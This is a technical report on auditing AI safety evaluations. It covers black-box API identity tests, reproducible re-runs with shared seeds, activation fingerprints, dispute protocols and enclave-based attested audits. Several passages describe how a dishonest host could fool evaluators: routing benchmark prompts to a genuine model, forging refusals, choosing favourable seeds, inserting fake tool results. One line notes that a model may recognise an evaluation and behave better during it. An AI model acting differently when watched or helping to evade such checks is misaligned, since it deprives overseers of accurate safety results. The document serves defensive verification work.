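An equality test needs several answers to the same prompt, which is expensive and easy for a suspicious host to notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the API. The evaluator instead generates many answers on a local copy of the model.

1. The evaluator sends 100 different prompts to the API, once each, and has the reference model answer each prompt 100 times.
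2. The reference model scores every answer. At each position it ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the rank of the token that the answer contains. Unusual answers get high scores.
3. The evaluator finds where each API answer falls among the 100 reference answers to the same prompt. An answer that scores higher than 97 of them has a percentile of 0.97, and a random number breaks ties.
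4. If the host is honest, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The evaluator sorts the n percentiles, r_(1) to r_(n), and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which measures how far they are from even spacing:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i)]².

The API produces only 3,000 tokens in all, at 30 per answer, though the local machine has to write 10,000 answers.

Zhu and colleagues measure a test's performance by its average power over all values of q from 0 to 1. A test that flagged 5% of hosts at random would score 0.05. Their test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 against 4-bit copies of three small models, and beat the MMD test on each. Against 8-bit copies, it scored 0.13 for Llama and 0.05 for both Gemma and Mistral, the same as random flagging. The MMD test did little better.

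The test was much better at detecting tampering. It scored between 0.86 and 0.90 when the host secretly added a jailbreak as a system prompt. It also detected retraining on harmful answers within the first pass through 500 examples. These changes affect a model's behaviour far more than rounding does, so they are easier to detect. Zhu and colleagues did not try a hidden prompt that makes a model more cautious, which would be more relevant to a safety evaluation. Such a prompt should be similarly easy to detect if it changes the answers as much.

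### Using the probabilities themselves

Some APIs return the text along with log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens. A log-probability is far more informative than a sampled token. In the earlier two-token example, scores of 2 and 1 give the first token a probability of 73.1%. If quantisation lowers the first score to 1.9, the probability becomes 71.1%. An evaluator who saw only the sampled tokens would need nearly 4,000 samples at that position to have an 80% chance of noticing. One who saw the log-probability could notice the change after one request, provided that ordinary differences between machines are smaller than it.

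Cai and colleagues conclude that log-probabilities give stronger guarantees than text but are often unavailable. Of the 11 API providers they surveyed in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, five others returned between one and five, and Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Mistral and Nebius returned none. Providers have a reason to be wary, because researchers have shown how to reconstruct a model's full set of scores through an API. Several large providers then removed or restricted the feature that made this possible.

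### Honest hosts that look dishonest

All of these tests check whether the API matches one particular reference, but honest hosts may run the same model with different temperatures, cut-offs for unlikely tokens, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. Trivial differences can also affect the results. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model on Hugging Face's API, the MMD test flagged it every time because the API left out a space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the test flagged the model only 21% of the time.

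*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, distinguishes honest changes in settings from occasional model substitution. An honest change, such as a higher temperature, makes all the answers in a batch somewhat more surprising. A host that substitutes another model 10% of the time leaves most of the batch unchanged but adds a few answers that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write at any temperature.

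The evaluator first scores every answer with the claimed model's weights. The surprisal of a token, s_t, is minus the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have a high surprisal. At temperature T, the model's own probabilities also give the surprisal to expect at each position, H_t, and its variance, σ_t². The score of the whole answer is

z(T) = Σ_t (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ_t σ_t²),

which is roughly the number of standard deviations by which the answer is more surprising than a typical one. The evaluator then tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the scores of the batch add up to nearly zero. This removes most of the shift that an honest setting causes. Finally, the evaluator counts the answers that still score above 3.

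Even honest batches contain a few odd answers. To set a limit, Mei and colleagues ran the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with various temperatures, penalties and prompts. For each configuration they found the count that honest batches exceed only 5% of the time, and they used the highest of these counts as the limit. For short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200, so an eighth odd answer would get the host flagged.

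They tried the method on 26 endpoints they judged honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and 9 serving Gemma-4-31B-it. They also collected answers from six substitute models on seven endpoints, for a total of 143,955 responses and about $30 in API charges. Simulated audits flagged each of the honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When they left the penalties out of the legitimate settings, the audit flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time on short answers.

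The power depends heavily on how similar the substitute is to the claimed model. The table gives the results for 200 requests.

| Claimed model and answer length | Substitute | q = 5% | q = 10% | q = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 30 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B from another host | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 400 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B from another host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 400 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
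| Gemma-4-31B-it, up to 30 tokens | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, up to 400 tokens | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

At 10% substitution, API-TAIL's power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and answer length. Adapted versions of the MMD and rank-based tests, under the same rule for what counts as honest, detected nothing at that share, because a limit loose enough to accept every honest configuration also accepted the substitutes. But API-TAIL almost completely missed one substitute on long answers, the previous release of Qwen served by its own developer, and doubling the number of requests didn't help. The test might therefore also miss a developer that quietly served its last model in place of its new one.

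Mei and colleagues also made the mixtures themselves, combining answers from the substitutes with genuine ones, so the results do not show how well the method would work against a host trying to beat it. They count 8-bit and 4-bit weights as legitimate configurations, so a host that quantises the model counts as honest. That may suit a customer who mainly wants the right model, but not an evaluator who needs the exact weights that were tested.

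### Prompts that the host recognises

The formula for randomised substitution uses the same q for every prompt, but a host can vary it. In benchmark evasion, the host compares incoming prompts with known test questions, then sends matches to the genuine model and the rest to the cheaper one. It can match prompts by hash, wording or general similarity to a benchmark. Cai and colleagues point out that the host can also obtain genuine log-probabilities for the matching prompts, so the audit finds nothing wrong.

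The usual defence is to make audit prompts look like ordinary traffic. Zhu and colleagues take theirs from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and send each one only once, because a host could easily spot ten copies of the same Wikipedia fragment. They acknowledge that they have not tested their method against a host that knows exactly how it works.

Commercial users may get a cheaper model than the one they pay for. Safety evaluators face the harder problem of a host that gives them a safer model than the one users have. To save money, a host has to substitute on a large share of its traffic, which gives an auditor plenty of chances to notice. But it can pass a safety test by switching only the evaluator's requests, which may be a few thousand out of billions, and this costs almost nothing. The evaluator can't easily hide, because five hundred requests for dangerous help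 don't look like ordinary traffic, and the host may recognise the evaluator's account whatever the prompts. There seem to be no public cases of a developer switching models for evaluators, but an outsider would have trouble detecting one.

A host that mixes in answers from a substitute model can raise a safety score more by choosing which answers to replace than by replacing them at random. Suppose the genuine model refuses 400 of the 500 dangerous requests, or 80%, and the substitute refuses everything. If the host picks 50 prompts at random for the substitute, the genuine model would have refused about 40 of them anyway, so the score rises only to about 82%. If the host instead runs the genuine model first and replaces 50 of the answers in which it complied, the score rises to 90%, the figure in the published claim. This filter is a normal safeguard if every user gets it, but if only evaluators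 get it, the result is false for everyone else.

An identity test on ordinary prompts would miss this, because the genuine model answers all of them. API-TAIL needs only one answer per prompt, so the evaluator could instead apply it to the 500 safety answers. However, refusals tend to be short and formulaic, and two related models may well refuse in nearly the same words. The genuine model may also recognise an evaluation without the host's help and behave better during it. An identity test would not detect this, because the model answering is the genuine one.

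### When nobody outside has the weights

The main limitation is that most of these tests need a reference to compare the API with. The rank-based test and API-TAIL both require the model's weights, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. Log-probabilities from an API would be a poor replacement for the weights. When Mei and colleagues restricted their scoring to the 20 most likely tokens at each position, power on long Qwen answers fell from 69% to 8%, because the tokens that reveal a substitute are usually too unlikely to be among those 20.

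An evaluator who has the weights and enough computing power can run the safety test directly, without the API. The identity test is still useful in that case for checking whether the result applies to the hosts that people actually use, since many of them failed in 2024. Outsiders can neither run the safety test directly nor use the identity test on closed frontier models, where they most need to know what they are testing.

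They can still check the many companies that resell access to closed models, using the developer's official API as the reference if the evaluator trusts the developer. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real Money, Fake Models*, using the MMD test and a second method that identifies models by their characteristic answers. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's on both mathematics and science questions. The researchers caution that a pass does not certify a reseller, because the test covers only the prompts sent.

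*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies models by the limits of what they know. In tests on 16 endpoints from eight model families, the method detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money. It also raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself, but with so few checks, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. Neither study helps if the developer is under suspicion, because the developer also controls the reference.

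Gao and colleagues suggest using the MMD test to find out whether the model behind an API has changed, by comparing the API's answers with its own earlier ones. The test doesn't require the reference to be a set of weights or to come from a trustworthy source. An evaluator could send 25 harmless prompts ten times each on the day of the safety test, store the 250 answers, and repeat this monthly. If the test detects a difference between the new and stored answers, the safety result may no longer apply. At a 5% significance level, an unchanged model would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm over 12 monthly checks, so the evaluator would need a stricter level, about 0.4% per check. The evaluator couldn't tell from a real alarm what had changed or whether it mattered, because an update to the weights and a new default system prompt can change the answers in similar ways. But the alarm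 would be grounds to ask the developer and run the safety test again.

The same comparison would work between accounts. An evaluator could send identical prompts through its official account and an ordinary paid one, and test whether the answers come from the same distribution. This addresses the worry that evaluators get a safer model than ordinary users more directly than anything else an outsider can do without the weights. But to detect a filter that acts only on dangerous requests, the evaluator has to send such requests from the ordinary account, and the host may block that account or take legal action. Developers also try out new versions on some of their users, so a difference might have an innocent explanation.

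Comparisons over time and between accounts can show that a developer is inconsistent, but not that it is serving the model it named. A developer that gave everyone the same wrong model from the first day would pass both. To rule that out, outsiders need some cooperation from the host. The host could serve the model from attested hardware, or it could disclose the random numbers it used in sampling so that someone with access to the weights can repeat part of the run.

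## Re-running part of the evaluation

A verifier who has the model's weights can run the prompts again and compare the answers with the reported ones. Unlike most software, a language model can give different answers when the same prompts are run twice, even if nobody has cheated. The verifier therefore needs either a comparison that allows for such differences or a set-up that prevents them.

### Why an honest re-run gives different text

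Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Going from left to right, it gets 1,004, rounds this to 1,000, and then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it adds the 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Each pass through a large model involves billions of additions, and a slightly different total can change which token scores highest.

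*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes differences between repeated runs mainly to changes in batch size. A busy server batches each request with whatever else has arrived. Its kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on the GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Many people instead blame the GPU itself, because its many cores can finish in an unpredictable order, but according to the post, a GPU that processes exactly the same batch of requests twice gives exactly the same numbers.

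To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

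The company then rewrote the kernels to add numbers in the same order at any batch size, and all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the faster of two versions of the fix took 42 seconds to do work that normally takes 26. The fix also requires the same chip and software each time, because a different GPU may add the numbers in a different order.

Some serving software now records such choices. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026), built to keep training and serving consistent, hashes a list of every choice that can affect the numerical results. It also splits a model across a given number of chips only if someone has proven that the results stay identical. A verifier could use a hash like this to check that its set-up matches the host's before re-running anything.

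### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Most verifiers won't have the same equipment as the host. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) propose a check for this situation called Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference". It relies on the seed, the starting number from which software computes its random choices. The same seed always gives the same choices, so if the host and the verifier share it, the host can't explain an unexpected token as luck.

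Many serving programs choose tokens by the Gumbel-max method. The software draws a random number g_i for each possible token i from a Gumbel distribution, a standard statistical distribution. It multiplies this by the temperature T, adds it to the model's score z_i, and picks the token with the highest total:

t = argmax_i (z_i + T g_i).

Each token comes up with the usual probability for its score and temperature over many draws, but only one token is correct for a single draw with a known seed. The check has five steps.

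1. The host and the verifier agree on the weights, their precision, the temperature, any cut-offs for unlikely tokens, and the seed.
2. The host generates the answers and hands them over.
3. The verifier feeds each prompt and its finished answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass. The copy can score every position at once because it doesn't have to wait for one token before starting on the next.
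4. At each position, the verifier recreates the random numbers and calculates how far the total of the host's token, c, falls short of the highest total:

   d = min[ max_i (z_i + T g_i) − (z_c + T g_c), Δ ].

The cap, Δ, stops a few extreme values from dominating the result.
5. The verifier averages d over many tokens and flags the host if the average is above a threshold.

In this invented example, a model answering a dangerous request has three candidates for its first token, and the temperature is 1.

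| Token | Score z | Random number g | Total | d if the host reports this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 2.00 | −0.30 | 1.70 | 0 |
| "Here" | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.65 | 0.05 |
| "Sorry" | −1.00 | 0.20 | −0.80 | 2.50 |

The verifier's copy picks "Sure". If the host reported "Here", rounding on its machine could have swapped the two totals, which are very close. Rounding could hardly explain "Sorry", but without the seed the verifier would have no grounds to object to it, because an honest host would produce it about 3.5% of the time.

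The verifier has to run its copy of the model on the host's text rather than generate a new answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens match when the verifier does this. If exactly 98% matched, independently at each position, only 13% of 100-token answers would match in full, so a verifier that required whole answers to match would fail most honest hosts.

To set the threshold, the verifier runs the model on trusted machines in each configuration it would accept and records how high the average gets. With Llama 3.1 8B, at least 99% of tokens from honest set-ups had a d that rounded to 0.00. With a 4-bit copy of the model, 1% of tokens had a d above 1.04.

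### How many tokens the check needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models, with 2,000 prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. They report its performance as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a batch of tokens from a faulty set-up scores higher than a batch from an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three.

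| What the host changed | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rounded the weights to 4 bits | 0.978 | 0.9993 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rounded the stored results for earlier tokens to 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

These figures average over strict and lenient thresholds. When the researchers counted only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches, the result for 4-bit weights fell to 0.977 at 300 tokens but was still 1.000 at 1,000. Token-DiFR is a large improvement on testing from outside. It detects 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, while the rank-based test, which does not use the seed, could barely detect them.

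The 500-prompt safety test has 50,000 tokens, more than enough for everything in the table except the change of temperature. The host needed 50,000 passes, one per token, while the verifier needs 500, one per answer. Because each of the verifier's passes covers 100 tokens, reading a finished text is often three to five times as fast as writing it, rather than 100 times.

Differences between chips make small changes harder to detect. When the honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B included both A100 and H200 GPUs, they varied so much that the average of d could not reliably reveal the higher temperature. It also missed a simulated bug that made the software choose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. With identical equipment on both sides, the method detected both changes within a few thousand tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some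 of its parts. In such models, the other requests in a batch can affect which parts are used.

The software affects the results as well as the chip. Running the same Qwen weights on Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM's caused differences about as large as rounding the stored results to 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues left those runs out of the set they treated as honest, but acknowledged that the user has to decide what differences to tolerate. The parties to a safety test should decide this before they see any results, or they will argue over whether a check failed because of a fault or just a different setup.

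### Forged refusals and chosen seeds

A few forged answers barely change an average over 50,000 tokens. A host could turn a dangerous answer into a refusal by forcing the first word to be "Sorry" and letting the genuine model write the rest with the right seed. Only the first token would have a high d. If the host did this to 50 answers, and each forged token had a d of 2.5 as in the example, the average would rise by only 0.0025.

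The verifier can deal with this by looking at the extreme values. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, about one token in 10,000 had a d above 1.8, so an honest 50,000-token test should contain about five, and another 50 would be obvious. When Karvonen and colleagues used only the most extreme scores, they could also detect their simulated bug perfectly with 10,000 tokens, despite the mixed chips.

The host must not choose the seeds. If a model refuses each dangerous request 80% of the time, a host that tries two seeds for every prompt, and keeps a refusal if either seed gives one, will report a refusal rate of about 96%. Every answer will still pass the check, because the model did write it with the stated seed. The verifier should therefore supply the seeds, or both sides should derive them from something already fixed, such as the hash of each prompt.

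Many hosts don't let users set the seed. A verifier can instead compare the average surprisal of the tokens, but this needs five to ten times as many tokens to detect some changes, including quantisation. A host can also defeat this check by adjusting the temperature of a quantised model until the average matches the expected value.

The alternative is to run the test at temperature zero, where the seed has no effect. Karvonen and colleagues did this in November 2025 with five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertises. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest host could pass this kind of audit by serving the genuine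 model only for requests at temperature zero.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

A quantised model usually picks the same token as the original, so the verifier can't use most tokens to tell the two apart. Their activations, the numbers a model computes internally to produce each token, differ even when the token is the same. The host can send a short summary of these activations, called a fingerprint, with the text. The verifier then runs its own copy of the original model on the text and compares the fingerprints.

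*TOPLOC* (2025) records the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer and packs them into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. That comes to about 400 kilobytes for the 500-prompt test, less than a thousandth of the size of the activations themselves. In its experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms.

Karvonen and colleagues dispute part of this. They say *TOPLOC* misses small changes such as quantisation because it uses a single threshold for all models. When they fitted a threshold to each case, *TOPLOC*'s fingerprints detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens, so the weakness seems to be in the threshold rather than the fingerprints.

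Their own version, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the list of activations, a, by a random matrix P, which the host and the verifier generate from a shared seed. This shrinks thousands of numbers to a few dozen at most. The verifier does the same with its own activations, â, and measures the distance

‖Pa − Pâ‖.

Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so activations that were far apart will probably stay far apart after projection. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, and the fingerprints were 25% to 75% smaller than TOPLOC's for the same accuracy. Mismatched chips are a problem here too. To detect 8-bit stored results with an AUC of 0.999, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token when both sides used H200s and 7.25 when the host used an A100.

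A more serious limitation for safety testing is that fingerprints show only that a text is consistent with a model. A host can take any text, including a refusal that an employee typed, run the genuine model over it once and record the activations. The fingerprint will be perfect even though the model didn't write the text. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this matters little if the host wants to save money, since it would have to run the expensive model anyway. But a developer that wants a better safety score would gladly pay for the extra passes. For a safety test, then, fingerprints are useful for checking the weights, but the verifier also needs the seed to check that the model chose the words.

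### Exact reproduction and the settling of disputes

Gensyn, a company that builds tools for decentralised AI, tries to remove the differences between machines instead of tolerating them. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes RepOps, a library of operations that always adds numbers in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, for example, the chip can work on all the entries of the result in parallel, but it has to add the terms within each entry one after another. Honest hosts with different GPUs then get the same output down to the last bit, so if two hosts' outputs differ, at least one is wrong.

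In Verde, the paper's second part, a client gives the same job to two or more hosts. If their results differ, a referee determines which result is correct. The client can be the referee, and the referee doesn't need a computer capable of running the model.

1. The parties agree on the model, the inputs and the exact sequence of operations.
2. Each host runs the job and sends the referee a hash of its output. If the hashes match, the referee accepts the output.
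3. If they differ, the hosts send hashes of their intermediate results at regular intervals. The referee finds the last one on which they agree. The hosts repeat the stretch after it with more frequent hashes, and so on until a single step is in dispute.
4. For that step, the hosts send hashes covering the inputs and outputs of each operation, and the referee finds the first operation at which they differ.
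5. If one host used the wrong operation or the wrong input, the referee can tell from the agreed sequence and the earlier hashes. If both started from the same inputs and got different outputs, the referee carries out that one operation and sees who was right.

In the running example, a step would be one pass through the model. With 20 hashes per round, the referee could narrow 50,000 passes down to one in four rounds. A single operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

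The procedure guarantees the right result if at least one host is honest. If both are dishonest and give the same false output, no dispute arises and the referee accepts it. Arun and colleagues therefore want hosts that are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as hosts renting from the same data centre might. Correlated errors are again a problem, but a milder one, because one independent host is enough to expose the others.

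RepOps is slower because it makes results exactly reproducible. On an 80-gigabyte A100, it took 98% longer than standard software to run the 8-billion-weight Llama model. Since two hosts do the work, the total GPU time is about four times that of an ordinary run. On an older T4 chip, even a 1-billion-weight model took 218% longer. The 2025 version also worked only on a single GPU with 32-bit numbers, though most models run at 16 bits or fewer.

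Gensyn has since removed some of these limits. Its developer documentation describes the Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), a product built on RepOps that runs models of up to 72 billion weights across several GPUs and supports a 16-bit format. Support for quantised models is still experimental and requires an H100 chip. Some of REE's components are proprietary, so a verifier who uses it has to trust Gensyn's software as well as the result.

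Each REE run produces a receipt, a file with hashes of the model version, settings, prompt and output. The "validate" command only confirms that the hashes match the receipt's contents, so an invented answer with correctly computed hashes would pass. The "verify" command repeats the run and compares the output. A receipt from a genuine run can still fail this check, because software updates have changed the last digits of some operations' results and the way some models split text into tokens. Gensyn advises verifying an old receipt with the version that produced it, so evaluators who want their results to stay checkable for years will have to archive the software along with the answers.

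Gensyn has also applied this approach to grading. If the grader is a closed language model behind an API, its owner can update it without notice, and nobody can then reproduce the grades. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* presents a service in which an open model does the grading on reproducible software and Verde settles disputes. In the running example, the service could decide which of the 500 answers count as refusals, and anyone could repeat the grading.

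Judge was first used in a game in which AI models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as evidence was gradually revealed. Judge then ruled on the answer. This task is quite different from a safety evaluation. Judge's current status is unclear. Gensyn's website lists it among the applications on the company's test network, but the opening page of the developer documentation does not list it among either the current or the discontinued tools.

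### How many answers to re-run

A verifier doesn't have to repeat the whole test. If a share f of the answers is false, a randomly chosen answer is genuine with probability 1 − f, and k of them are all genuine with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one false answer is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If the host forged 50 of the 500 answers, f is 10%, and 29 checks find at least one forgery with a probability of about 95%. That means repeating 2,900 tokens, or 5.8% of the test. (The true probability is slightly higher, because the verifier doesn't draw the same answer twice.)

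The number of checks depends mainly on how small a fraud the verifier wants to catch. Each forged answer can move the score on the 500-question test by at most 0.2 percentage points, so a host that forges 10% of the answers can raise it by up to 10 points, for example from 80% to the published 90%. A one-point shift requires at least five forged answers, and catching at least one of them with the same 95% confidence takes about 225 checks, nearly half the test. Catching a single forged answer would take 475. Spot checks can therefore catch large frauds with few checks, but they're little help if the result is close to a legal limit and a few answers decide it.

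The formula holds only if a check always detects a false answer. If checks detect only half of false answers, the verifier needs 59 checks instead of 29. With a false alarm rate of 1% per check, 29 checks of honest answers will produce at least one false alarm a quarter of the time. Exact reproduction avoids both problems. With Token-DiFR, the verifier can look for extreme values in each of the 29 answers and also average over all 2,900 tokens to see whether the host used the wrong weights throughout.

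The host has to commit to all 500 answers, for example by publishing a hash of the file, before anyone chooses which ones to check. The choice also has to be unpredictable, because a host that knew in advance which 29 prompts the verifier would repeat could answer those honestly and invent the rest. Finding one false answer discredits the whole result, and in some networks the host also loses a deposit.

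### Tests in which the model uses tools

Many safety tests now give the model a task that takes hours and let it search the web, run programs and edit files. Its output at each step depends on what the tools returned at earlier steps. A verifier who reruns such a task from the beginning is likely to get a different transcript, because web pages change and a single different token can lead the model to run a different command.

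The usual solution is to record what the tools returned and feed the same results to the model again. REE doesn't run tools itself. Gensyn recommends that developers save the name and definition of each tool, the request, the exact output, the time and any source material. The verifier can then check every token the model wrote against this record, as it would for an ordinary answer. A calculator gives the same result every time, so the verifier can check its output directly, but a live web search may be impossible to repeat.

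The record can be false, and Gensyn points out that a receipt doesn't prove that a tool returned accurate data. In a test of whether a model can break into a computer, a host could insert a fake "access denied" message at the decisive moment. The model would give up and look harmless, yet every token it wrote would pass the check. To detect this, the verifier has to repeat the tool calls too. That is feasible if the test runs in a sealed environment whose exact starting state, clock and random numbers the evaluator has saved. It is much harder if the model had access to the internet, or if several agents worked at once and the timing of their messages affected what they did.

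Spot checks also work less well on long tasks. If a host forges one tool result in a 500-step task and the verifier repeats 29 random steps, the chance of hitting the forged one is only 5.8%, even though that step may have decided the outcome. Repeating every step of a few randomly chosen tasks is better. This takes more computation but leaves no decisive step in those tasks unchecked.

### Who can re-run a test

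All of these methods require the model's weights and a machine that can run them. For an open-weight model, any university or company with enough GPUs can verify the evaluation. For a closed model, only the developer and anyone it trusts with the weights or allows to work on its computers can re-run the test. Even METR's employee-like access at Anthropic doesn't cover the model's architecture, so METR probably couldn't build an independent copy of the model.

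An outside verifier could instead work on the developer's premises. The verifier would hash the weights, compare the result with the hash the developer published before the test, and regenerate a random sample of the answers. But the developer would control the machine and could tamper with both the hash and the answers. Rival governments would be even less likely to accept a check run on each other's equipment.

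Developers have their own reason to adopt these methods, which also catch accidental errors. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The software wrongly excluded the most likely tokens, and Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A developer that already logs its seeds and re-runs samples to find such errors could give an outside verifier the same records with little extra work.

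The re-run could also take place somewhere that neither side controls. *EigenAI* (Alves, Patankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a service whose operators run a model on one fixed type of GPU and publish an encrypted, signed log of each request and response. For a limited time, anyone can demand a re-run inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The person who demands the re-run doesn't need to run the model, but has to trust the chip.

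## Running the evaluation inside attested hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can run the original evaluation as well as a re-run, so that nobody has to repeat it. The owner of an ordinary computer can cheat its users by reading their data, or by running a different program from the one they asked for and sending back false results (Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026). TEEs, also called enclaves, are designed to prevent both. They are already common in phones, which use them to protect cryptographic keys and recognise the phone's owner (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026).

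### From a chip's secret key to a signed report

Before an evaluator sends secret prompts to an enclave on someone else's machine, the following has to happen.

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
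2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. The machine's owner can copy the memory but gets only encrypted data.
3. The software loads in layers, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. In a measured boot, each layer hashes the next one before handing over to it. The machine typically combines the hashes into a running value,

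   m_k = H(m_(k−1) ‖ H(layer k)),

   where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. A change to any layer changes every later value, so the last one, the measurement, identifies the whole stack.
4. The software in the enclave generates a new pair of keys. The private key never leaves the enclave's memory.
5. The evaluator sends a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, the enclave's new public key and the nonce.
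6. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, checks the nonce and compares the measurement with the expected one. If everything matches, the evaluator encrypts the prompts so that only the enclave can read them, and sends them.

This exchange is called remote attestation. The nonce stops the host from replaying an old report. Including the enclave's public key in the report prevents the host from showing the evaluator a valid report from a genuine enclave while sending the prompts to another machine.

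The evaluator also has to know which measurement to expect. Trask and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, in which compiling the same public source code always gives exactly the same file. Anyone can then rebuild the software and calculate its measurement, and one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. The lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, are closed-source, so for these the evaluator has to trust the manufacturer, usually Intel or AMD. These layers are at least the same for every customer, so a host can't alter them to target one evaluator.

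A correct measurement doesn't guarantee that the software is safe. If an enclave runs a remote-login service, an administrator could log in after attestation and change the program, and the signed report would still look valid. Enclave software therefore leaves out remote login and restricts outgoing messages. With those precautions, Trask and colleagues argue, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to cheat the user.

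### Attestable Audits from upload to answer

Attestable Audits, by Schnabl and colleagues, is the most complete design for a safety evaluation of this kind, and it has six security goals. The attestation should identify the model's weights and code. It should also link the results to an approved version of the test. The weights and the test should stay secret. Outsiders should be able to inspect the enclave's software and the published hashes. The enclave should keep nothing from one session to the next. Users should be able to confirm that their answers come from the audited model.

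The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test, which consists of a program and a dataset. In the running example, the dataset is the 500 dangerous requests, and the program sends them to the model and counts the refusals. Three protocols follow, each of which starts a new enclave with its own keys and attestation.

| Protocol | What each party uploads | What the enclave does | What the enclave attests to |
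|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare (optional) | Developer: the full model, M | Quantises M and returns the smaller copy, M_q | The hashes of M and M_q |
| Audit | Developer: M_q. Auditor: the program and dataset | Runs the test and calculates the result, R | The hashes of M_q and of the test, with R |
| Inference | Developer: M or M_q. User: a prompt | Checks the model's hash and answers the prompt | The model's hash, the prompt, the answer and R |

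All uploads are encrypted so that only the enclave can open them. During the audit, the program and the model run in a sandbox, which prevents either from interfering with the enclave's measurements. The enclave then publishes the result and the attestation in a transparency log, and shuts down.

The program is allowed to output only one aggregate result, which limits how much of the model's weights a dishonest auditor could steal by encoding them in the output. A score between 0 and 500 can carry only about 9 bits of information, while the weights of even a small model take up billions of bits.

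For inference, a new enclave downloads the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its own. It stops if the hash of the developer's upload doesn't match. In the running example, the user receives an answer and a signed statement that identifies the model by its hash, gives its audit result of 450 refusals out of 500, and confirms that the model gave this answer to this prompt. If the answer is dangerous, the user can show the statement to a regulator, and the developer can't deny that its model wrote it. The hash check also prevents accidents, such as a company deploying the wrong version of a model or mixing up two audit results.

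According to the design's description, the audit attestation ties the result to the model and the test, but in the pseudocode the enclave signs only the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the result separately. In a system built from the pseudocode, someone who controlled the connection to the log could therefore attach a genuine attestation to a false score. An easy fix is for the enclave to sign the result, R, along with the hashes.

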